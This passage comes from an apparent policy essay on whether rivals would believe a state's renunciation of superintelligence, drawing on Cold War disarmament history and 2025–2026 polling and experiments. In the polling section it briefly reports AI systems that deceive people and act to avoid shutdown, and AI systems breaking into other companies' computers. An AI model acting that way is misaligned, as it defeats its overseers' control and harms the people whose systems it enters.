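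Washington's sincerity was doubtful too. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure other countries could not arm. Molotov told the UN that Baruch's plan was a way to keep the American monopoly. He was at least partly right, since Baruch preferred no deal to any compromise that would have weakened the American position.

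Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side changed its position in six months of talks. Ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, so the proposals went no further. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

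A government that renounces superintelligence could promise inspections without ever having to allow them. Molotov's fifth point promised inspection, but it placed no burden on the Soviet Union because no inspector ever came. Enforcement terms can also insult the state they are meant to bind. The State Department's earlier plan deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, and Baruch's one major change was to insist on them, according to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have helped, because any monitoring open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Inspectors in a modern data centre might cause a milder form of the same problem.

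### 1950: the Stockholm Appeal

The Soviet Union had its own bomb by March 1950, when the World Committee in Defense of Peace (1950) issued a petition in Stockholm. The petition demanded the outlawing of atomic weapons and "strict international control to enforce this measure", and declared that any government that used the bomb first would be a war criminal. It set no exit or reciprocity conditions and did not specify what form the control would take.

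Western governments cared more about the Stockholm Appeal's sponsors than its wording. The World Peace Council supported the appeal. The Cominform, Moscow's organisation for coordinating Communist parties, had created the Council in 1949. The Council's president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate and member of the French Communist Party. France removed him from its Atomic Energy Commission soon after the appeal because of his politics, according to Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic Weapons* (2026). The United States called the petition "a propaganda trick".

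The signature totals for the Stockholm Appeal increased suspicion abroad. Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* gives a total of 273,470,566, reportedly including every adult in the Soviet Union. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world* cites an encyclopaedia's figure of about 500 million. Nobody outside the Communist countries could check either number. Poland's Interior Ministry made a propaganda film about the collection of signatures. When every adult in a country signs, foreigners can tell that the state organised the signing but learn very little about what the signatories think.

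The campaign did not require the Soviet government to give up anything it would miss. Soviet factories went on making bombs, and the clause on first use would mainly have constrained the West, whose smaller armies could not have defended Europe without atomic weapons. The Korean War began in June, while volunteers were still collecting signatures.

Moscow had an answer to the charge of opportunism. The Otago Daily Times' *Atomic Weapons Ban* (1950) reported that the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia*, endorsing a separate Red Cross appeal in May, argued that the Soviet Union had demanded an unconditional ban with strict control when it had no atomic weapons and wanted the same terms now that it had them. This argument has some force, because a state that already has the weapon gives up more by accepting a ban. But the Soviet Union could have shown that it was sincere by inviting inspectors to a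 single plant, and it didn't. It went on to test a hydrogen bomb in 1955.

American officials therefore seem to have read the Soviet government correctly. They were less fair to the people who signed, many of whom had made their own decision. The philosopher Bertrand Russell feared nuclear war as much as anyone but disliked pro-Soviet peace propaganda and remained wary of campaigning beside Communists, according to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. In 1955 he nonetheless signed a manifesto on nuclear war with Albert Einstein, Joliot-Curie and eight others. By then he thought it important that such appeals come from people of different ideologies. Although some people had signed both texts, a government could not easily dismiss the manifesto as a rival's propaganda.

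The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence resembles the manifesto more than the Stockholm Appeal, since no government organised it and its signatories disagree on many other issues. That removes one reason to dismiss it, but a government that adopted its wording as policy would become its sponsor, and rival governments would then judge the Statement by their opinion of that government.

### 1969: Nixon gives up biological weapons

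On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Nixon (1969) also extended an existing promise against first use of lethal chemicals to cover incapacitating ones, and backed a British draft treaty against biological warfare while seeking to add "necessary safeguards". The State Department's historians, in the introduction to its volume on the period, call the renunciation a "unilateral decision" meant to prepare the way for two treaties.

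Nixon's first announcement left a gap because toxins, which are poisons made by living things, fell somewhere between biological and chemical weapons. He gave up military work on them only some months later, a decision that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the biologist Matthew Meselson. In the meantime, a suspicious Soviet analyst could have wondered whether the gap was deliberate.

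The United States lost little militarily by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon described their effects as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, which makes them poor weapons, and the country still had its nuclear arsenal to deter anyone who used them. But foreigners could see the consequences of the decision. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), written for the Nixon Foundation, recounts that the army destroyed its stocks and that part of its main biological research centre became a cancer laboratory.

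The Soviet government publicly reciprocated. It had been pressing the UN to ban chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Baruch had warned against this arrangement in 1946.

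The Soviet Union became one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that look after the treaty's documents. It then secretly broke the treaty by expanding its biological weapons programme, as David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand*. The West found out mostly by accident and through defectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders then debated how to cover up the programme as Britain and the United States protested.

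People often explain the Soviet programme by saying that Moscow never believed Nixon. The best-known witness is Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. But he joined in 1975, after the leadership had decided to expand the programme, and people who make illegal weapons have a motive to believe that the other side is making them too.

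*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American government study dated two weeks before Nixon's announcement, notes that Soviet planners, according to their own documents, expected NATO to use biological weapons in a war. The study predates the renunciation, so it can't show how they reacted to it, though people who started from that belief would have needed a lot of persuading.

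Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who became a Cold War historian, argued that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he was right, the United States undermined its own sincere renunciation. Nobody has shown how much those reports influenced the Kremlin.

The Soviet leadership may have had reasons for its secret programme other than disbelief in Nixon's renunciation. Soviet biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and the money also helped to rebuild a science that Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had wrecked. Leaders who believed Nixon might also have seen his renunciation as a naive mistake and built the weapons to have them to themselves. The programme's existence therefore does not show whether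 they thought the renunciation was a ploy. Disbelief seems likely among the programme's staff but remains unproven for the handful of leaders who took the decision, and the Russian military has kept its files closed.

The sincere and visible American renunciation of biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union, which cheated for well over a decade in the absence of inspections. The United States lost little, because it had never needed biological weapons to deter the Soviet Union. A state that renounced superintelligence might lose much more. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that cheated for a decade would have won long before any defector exposed it.

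### 1985 to 1987: Gorbachev stops testing

On 29 July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. Gorbachev extended it four times, although the United States went on testing. A test ban restricts the development of new warheads without removing any existing ones, so the offer was much smaller than those of 1946.

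American officials called Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests propaganda. They said the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and could go without testing for a while. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* argued that the American deterrent needed tests to stay reliable, and that Moscow wanted to weaken it so that the larger Soviet conventional forces could dominate Europe. It described Gorbachev as pursuing the same goals as earlier Soviet leaders. Still, refusing to join the moratorium embarrassed the administration. Time's *Disarming Tiff* reported in August that the administration had hoped the problem would quickly fade, but the Soviet public-relations advantage kept growing.

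On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that, if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. Time reported that the administration had disdained the proposal until then but "suddenly" began listening, because Soviet governments had refused such access for 25 years. In its reply of 19 December, held by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House put better verification before any limit on testing and recalled Reagan's invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada.

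Scientists then arranged the monitoring that the governments had not. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been arguing for seismic stations around the American and Soviet test sites. Cochran recalls that in October 1985 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two sides signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 for three American stations there, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's *The Soviet-American Project*, a Russian history of the work. They also agreed on Soviet equipment in the United States.

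Distant instruments can miss a small underground explosion or mistake it for an earthquake, which shakes the ground in much the same way. Stations within a few hundred kilometres can pick up far weaker signals and show how the local rock carries the waves, which scientists need to know to estimate an explosion's size. The Soviet Union wanted to prove that it was not testing during the moratorium, and the American stations could help to confirm this.

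The administration still refused. When Gorbachev extended the halt on 18 August 1986, the State Department's spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its friends, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). Two days later FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign media, judged that the extension seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

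The spokesman objected because the United States wanted to keep testing, so even a sincere Soviet halt was unwelcome. The earlier objection had been that Moscow might be cheating. Gorbachev had made a similar complaint about the American response in April, to members of Congress who visited after he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. If the Americans thought this was propaganda, he asked, "why not catch Gorbachev at his word"? The National Security Archive, which published the conversation, also found that Reagan's private reaction to the abolition plan was positive and that he had ordered a serious study of it, so the administration's public dismissals were poor evidence of what he thought. Reagan and Gorbachev later signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and Sanders has since held up their diplomacy as a model for AI.

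Soviet documents support the view that Gorbachev meant what he offered. An internal paper of 8 December 1986, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), proposed resuming tests after the first American one of 1987. The government then publicly announced the same condition. It cited national security, and the White House called the decision irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986). The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, finds that fear of nuclear disaster was an important motive for Gorbachev and the leaders around him, who were also influenced by the worldwide antinuclear movement. The moratorium was also a publicity campaign. A government can want good publicity for something it sincerely intends, but American analysts often wrote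 as if seeking publicity ruled out sincerity.

After an American test in early February 1987, Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the Soviet testing halt. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that Soviet officials ordered the American scientists at Semipalatinsk to switch off their instruments for at least three days. Testing resumed that month, ending a halt of more than 18 months. Moscow had let foreigners confirm that it was not testing but would not let them measure its tests, so the access was narrower than it had seemed.

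By September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 more underground tests, and the Soviet and American governments had agreed to begin full negotiations by 1 December on ending nuclear testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in 1991. The United States reciprocated in 1992, when Congress halted American tests, seven years after the first Soviet offer and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American military strength had forced them into the disarmament agreements of the period.

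### What separated the readings

| Offer | Cost to the side offering | Inspection | Did that side still want the weapon? | Rival's reading | How the reading has held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch plan, 1946 | Its monopoly, but only in the last stage | Built in, starting in the Soviet Union | Yes, until controls worked | A device to keep the monopoly | Partly right |
| Gromyko plan, 1946 | Nothing it yet had | Left to a committee, then promised | Yes, and it was building one | Propaganda | Right |
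| Stockholm Appeal, 1950 | Nothing | Demanded but never described | Its Soviet backers did | Propaganda | Right about the sponsor, unfair to many signatories |
| Nixon, 1969 | Stocks and laboratories of little military value | None | No | Matched in public; some Soviet scientists reportedly disbelieved it | The disbelief was wrong |
| Gorbachev, 1985 to 1987 | More than 18 months without tests | Offered, then partly allowed | He kept the arsenal but wanted to shrink it | Propaganda | Half right at best |

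Whether a government gave something up was a fairly good guide to whether its offer was honest, as the theory predicts. Nixon and Gorbachev gave something up before anyone else did, while Stalin's proposals required the Soviet Union to give up nothing. But rivals made poor use of this information. American officials spoke of Gorbachev's moratorium in 1985 much as they had spoken of Gromyko's draft in 1946, although Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and Stalin's government had stopped nothing.

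Foreign observers seem to have judged the speaker more than the offer. By 1985, American officials had seen four decades of Soviet peace campaigns, of which the Stockholm Appeal was the most famous, and a new leader could not erase that record in a few months. The Soviet scientists who doubted Nixon reasoned similarly. Governments that used disarmament as propaganda made it harder for their successors to be believed. If a state now announced that it was renouncing superintelligence while its companies kept working on it, the next government to make the promise sincerely would probably be harder to believe.

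Only inspection visibly softened a rival's attitude at the time, and its effect was limited. Gorbachev's letter led the White House to discuss verification, but the United States kept testing because it valued the tests for their own sake. A rival that wants to build superintelligence anyway might likewise demand verification, receive it, and raise another objection.

The best guide to whether a state's restraint would last was whether it still wanted the weapon, but this was also the hardest thing for a rival to see. Stalin's bomb programme was secret. The American army's lack of interest in germ weapons was easier to notice because the United States was dismantling its programme openly, yet some Soviet scientists apparently missed it or refused to believe it.

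The record contains almost no examples of governments reading a rival's renunciation as sincere but naive. American officials constantly accused Moscow of propaganda, but hardly ever called it sincere and foolish. If anyone read a renunciation as naive, it was probably the Soviet leaders who expanded their biological programme, and they had good reason not to write that down. The archives therefore probably understate how often governments see a rival's restraint as an opportunity.

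### How far the cases apply to superintelligence

These four cases were chosen from a single rivalry, and they are famous partly because suspicion was so strong. They can show how a renunciation fails to convince, but not how often that happens. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the 1946 talks are a single observation, that one large shock could have changed their outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

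The weapons in all four cases also existed already. Diplomats in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and officials who doubt it is possible may think a state that renounces it gives up nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe add that outsiders could detect a nuclear test more easily than they could detect most work on AI.

Nixon's case may be the least transferable of the four, although campaigners like it best. He gave up weapons whose military value his own government doubted and which no company sold. AI is already a major commercial technology, private firms do most of the work, and armies want it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a nuclear power gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. A leading state that renounced superintelligence would therefore be giving up something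 that it and its companies wanted badly. If it did stop, rivals would have more reason to believe the renunciation was sincere, but also more reason to expect the state to reverse it.

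## What surveys and experiments show

Researchers can attribute the same offer to different governments in an experiment to separate people's reactions to the offer from their reactions to the government making it, which historians cannot do from archives for an offer such as Gorbachev's moratorium. Opinion polls are more useful for judging whether a renunciation would last, since voters who turned against a ban could elect politicians who promised to repeal it.

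### The poll published with the 2025 Statement

The Future of Life Institute's main evidence that the public wants a ban is a poll of Americans that it released with the 2025 Statement. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that it surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the population. The stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers random variation in who took part, but not the effects of question wording or of the many people who ignore pollsters' text messages.

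The firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the Statement's definition. It told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics expected extreme risks. Most respondents had probably never considered the question and needed some explanation, so their answers are partly reactions to a text they had just read.

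Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported. These two groups make up the 64% that the Institute publicises. Hardin describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, although nearly half of them rejected superhuman AI outright. A government that lifted a ban after a favourable scientific report would probably lose those people's support.

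The Institute's other well-known figure is the 5% who support the status quo. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) identifies them as the people who want the technology "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette also counted those who would leave it to normal business processes, and the two groups together made up 16%. That seems a fairer estimate of how many Americans were content with how companies were working, though it is still a small minority.

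Respondents also rated several general approaches to advanced AI. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%. People could support as many approaches as they liked, including incompatible ones. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was still the most popular approach among them, so some must have supported both. Agreement with a single statement in a survey like this is weak evidence of a settled view.

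Among people who took a quiz about AI, 72% of high scorers opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone had heard the case for worrying. This weakens the result as evidence that better-informed voters would want a ban. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more inclined than average to let companies carry on.

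In a little-publicized result from Bryson Gillette's polling, 59% of respondents given a list of possible benefits of superhuman AI called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it. Since 64% wanted it held back, at least 23% must have held both views. If that 23% changed their minds because a foreign laboratory was pulling ahead, opposition would fall from 64% to 41%.

### Slower, but not stopped

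Later polls by other firms asked mostly about the pace of AI, not about superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Eight months later, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found almost the same, with 64% choosing "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). AI systems had broken into other companies' computers that summer, but the incidents apparently did not raise the share who thought AI was moving too fast. Public unease therefore looks fairly stable, which might reassure a rival, but it also seems less responsive to events than campaigners waiting for a warning shot may hope.

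Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The first group supports a conditional pause, not a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reported the same preference for slowing over stopping less than two weeks earlier. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters in an October poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question was about companies, and someone who distrusts OpenAI might feel differently about a government laboratory.

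Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, however, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People who mainly fear what a rival such as China would do with AI may want the United States to build superintelligence first rather than renounce it.

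Question wording has affected these results since the first calls for a pause. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check a YouGov survey on pausing some kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, compared with around 60% in the YouGov survey, and attributed the difference to its own more neutral wording. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an analysis from the same period, cites two versions of a question from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In both, 72% preferred to slow AI down, while the share who preferred to speed it up was 8% in the short version and 15% in the more detailed one. In these polls, wording affected support for a pause much more than support for slowing down.

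### If other countries carry on

Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would still support restraint if other countries refused to join, the condition that matters most to a rival. The Politico Poll of September 2026 came close. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, also wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same poll, but people can think a disaster possible without being terrified of it, and evidently without being willing to give up much to avoid it.

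Fox News also mentioned China in its question but got a very different result. It asked voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage the risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Fox described both options attractively and mentioned no drawbacks, while Politico's respondents had to consider that caution could mean falling behind. A politician who wanted to repeal a ban would talk about falling behind, so the Politico result is probably the better guide to how a renunciation would fare in a campaign.

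In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll does not show which one they would give up. The results suggest that an American government could defend restraint to most voters as long as the two goals did not visibly conflict. That conflict would appear when a foreign company released a better system, which is also when a rival would be watching most closely to see whether the policy held.

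The partisan gap in concern about falling behind matters more to a foreign government than the overall majority. If a Democratic Congress passed a ban, officials in Beijing would have to consider whether the next Republican president would end it, and that president's voters would be the ones who care most about the lead. Broad support for caution does not show that those voters would punish a leader for ending a ban. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so the issue was not yet tied to one party. That might change if a ban became known as Bernie Sanders's project.

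### Britain and China

In January 2025 YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, the campaign group that later drafted Alex Sobel's bill. It found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, while 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Like Americans, Britons preferred safety rules to prohibitions. The British government still did not back the bill, and a British ban would be little guide to how Americans would react to falling behind.

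Surveys that include China have mostly measured attitudes to AI products. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This is some evidence that a Chinese government would face less popular pressure to renounce superintelligence. But people who like AI products may still fear a machine that could overpower the state, and online samples in China overrepresent city dwellers and graduates. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Polls are a weaker guide to how long a policy would last in China, because the Communist Party can keep or drop it without an election.

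### The same plan from Reagan and from Gorbachev

In 1986 the psychologist Constance Stillinger and colleagues, including Lee Ross of Stanford University, asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area for their opinion of a nuclear disarmament plan. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once and then reduce the rest over about 15 years until none were left. The researchers described the same terms to everyone but told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, some from a group of unnamed analysts, and the rest from Gorbachev.

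*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reports that 90% of those who thought Reagan had written the plan judged that it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% among those who thought the analysts had written it and 44% among those who thought Gorbachev had. Ross calls this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value an offer less because a rival made it. Gorbachev had proposed such a plan early that year, so the people who liked it as Reagan's were approving of a Soviet offer.

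Compared with attributing the proposal to the analysts, Reagan's name raised support by only 10 points, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Most of the effect therefore came from distrust of the rival, not loyalty to the president. This is a modest reason to let a neutral body propose mutual restraint on superintelligence, since the same terms might then meet less resistance in both capitals.

It can be reasonable to trust an offer less because a rival made it. A Soviet leader presumably knew things about his own forces that a pedestrian in California did not, and he was unlikely to propose a plan that hurt them. The Soviet Union also had larger conventional armies in Europe, so scrapping nuclear weapons on both sides might well have favoured it. Some of the 46-point gap between the two leaders may come from sensible reasoning of this kind.

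The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by simple inference alone. Stanford students were campaigning for the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Ross and his colleagues described two compromises to them, selling some shares immediately or setting a deadline for selling all of them. When students heard that the university was about to sell some shares, 40% rated that plan as the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to set a deadline instead, 85% rated selling some shares immediately as the bigger concession. When neither plan was imminent, 69% did. The students seemed to value a concession more when they were not about to get it.

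Critics abroad could discount a renunciation of superintelligence in the same way. If Washington gave up superintelligence but kept its data centres, they could decide that the data centres were what mattered most. If it also limited the data centres, they could point to the researchers or to military AI. The critics might be right, since governments often hold back what they value most, but the students cannot all have been right, because their rankings changed according to what was on offer.

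The basic effect has also appeared in a live conflict. The Decision Lab's *Why is negotiation so difficult?* describes a study by Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross in which Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. The participants had a great deal at stake and knew the conflict well, so the result is harder to dismiss as careless answers from passers-by.

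Unlike disarmament and peace plans, a unilateral renunciation doesn't ask a rival country to give anything up, at least at first, so the rival has less reason to suspect a trap. That suspicion would probably be stronger once the renouncing state asked others to follow or offered its rival a treaty.

### Why costly concessions may persuade the wrong people

According to signalling theory, a government can overcome this distrust by making a concession that an insincere government would not make. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether that works on people who start out suspicious, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, Iran made real sacrifices that inspectors could check. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accepted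 close inspection.

Americans already inclined to trust other countries took Iran's concessions as good news and changed their minds most. Suspicious Americans mostly discounted the concessions, so the two groups moved further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their general outlook and look for flaws in evidence that does not.

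An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from the ordinary model of costly signals. Suppose two officials learn that a rival has opened its computing centres to inspectors. Suppose also that a sincere state is six times as likely to do this as an insincere one. An official who began with a 60% belief in the rival's sincerity should rise to 90%, and a sceptic who began at 10% should rise to 40%. Both move by 30 points. But if the sceptic decides that insincere states would probably admit inspectors too, so that a sincere state is only one and a half times as likely to do it, the sceptic rises only to 14%. The signal has then mainly moved the official who already leaned towards believing the rival, and the gap between the two has grown from 50 points to 76.

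This is a problem because the sceptics often have the deciding vote. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. In most governments the defence ministry and the intelligence services also have a large say, and being suspicious is part of their staff's job. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a government has to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to reassure. For superintelligence, that might mean giving a rival's generals the evidence they ask for, such as access to military laboratories, even if the rival's scientists would accept much less.

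The Iran nuclear agreement also shows that public support doesn't guarantee a government will keep to a deal. In a CNN poll in May 2018, 63% of Americans thought the United States should stay in the agreement, but Trump withdrew that same week. Iran had made its concessions to a government that kept its side of the deal, then lost the benefits when the next government withdrew.

### A hawk's promise and a dove's promise

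In April and May 2021, researchers gave 4,575 American adults a scenario set in the Arctic in 2027, where the United States and Russia both have military bases. A fictional Russian president announces that he is closing some of his bases and wants to find common ground. The researchers randomly varied whether he was known for preferring military or diplomatic solutions, and whether he closed one base or most of them. They then asked whether the American president should close bases in return.

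One group read that the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. The other group read the reverse.

| Stronger power at the start | Russia closes | Americans who would close bases in return | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 base of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 bases of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
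| Russia | 1 base of 9 | 18% | 3 points, which could be chance |
| Russia | 7 bases of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

Respondents thought the dove more sincere than the hawk. After the small concession, they were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. They also tended to reciprocate his concession, except where Russia started ahead and closed a single base. In that case they believed him just as readily but would not reciprocate, because Russia would still have been stronger after the United States matched the concession.

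This is discouraging for a leading AI power. Suppose the United States renounced superintelligence but, as Tegmark proposes, kept competing in everything else. A Chinese official who thinks superintelligence is a distant fantasy would see a small concession, like closing one base of nine. He might believe the Americans and still see no reason to stop. An official who expects superintelligence within a few years would see the United States giving up the decisive advantage, and would find it much more attractive to do the same. The response would therefore depend on how seriously the rival takes superintelligence as well as on how much it trusts the renouncing government.

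A gesture that involved a greater sacrifice did not reliably narrow the gap between the hawk and the dove. Earlier research found, however, that hawks have an advantage at home, because voters assume that a leader who distrusts the enemy would not make peace without good reason. Together, these findings suggest that it is hard for one leader to ease both main doubts about a renunciation, whether it is sincere and whether it will last. A president known for wanting to beat China could win American voters' support for a ban and perhaps make it last, but foreigners would be more likely to suspect a ploy. A long-standing campaigner against the AI companies would seem more sincere abroad, but rivals would have more reason to expect the next government to undo the policy.

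### From the public to officials

All these experiments tested ordinary people, but officials would judge a real renunciation. The Arctic researchers looked separately at respondents who most resembled officials in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics, and found that they reacted much like everyone else. This is some evidence that officials would react similarly. But officials also have intelligence reports, which might make them rely less on a leader's reputation, and firmer opinions about foreign leaders, which might make them rely on it more.

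Leaders also decide in groups. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes on his website, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed it less when they received new information. Resolve is willingness to stand firm in a dispute, which is different from sincerity about a promise. But if groups are also slow to revise their first impressions of sincerity, a cabinet would take longer to believe a renunciation than most survey experiments suggest.

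Most of the participants were also American, but the foreign government most likely to judge an American renunciation is China's. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching experiments in both countries on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, and found security dilemma thinking in both publics. They also found that asking people to take the other side's point of view, which is often recommended for reducing mistrust, could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's goals or identity.

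## How governments have answered the calls

Nobody has run experiments on heads of government, but in 2026 many of them had to say publicly what they thought of restraining AI, in answer to campaigners, opposition politicians and, at the United Nations, one another. Their answers are mostly about policy at home. None of them was responding to a rival's renunciation, so a minister who rejects a British ban might still welcome a Chinese one.

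The reasons officials give offer some idea of how they would judge a rival. An official who thinks the danger is invented would probably suspect the motives of a foreign government that claimed to be acting on it. An official who thinks any country that stops alone will lose would probably expect that government to change its mind. But public reasons can differ from private ones. The Reagan administration dismissed Gorbachev's proposals as propaganda while studying one of them seriously. Historians will not see most of the files from 2026 for decades.

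### Washington

In his farewell address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI" and called for a multilateral framework to manage its risks. Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later and rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

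Trump's case was partly economic. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He also argued that "the very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying it about AI. Borenstein traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report, which was about the world passing an agreed limit on warming, not about everyone dying.

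By using the word "scheme", Trump came close to calling the proposals a ploy. But he was accusing international officials and activists, not a rival state, and the proposals were for oversight, not prohibition. The climate comparison implies that the warnings are false, whether or not the people giving them are sincere. The argument about growth does not depend on anyone's motives, since a government that wants the technology for its own sake would reject even an honest offer to stop together. The State Department took much the same position on nuclear tests in 1986.

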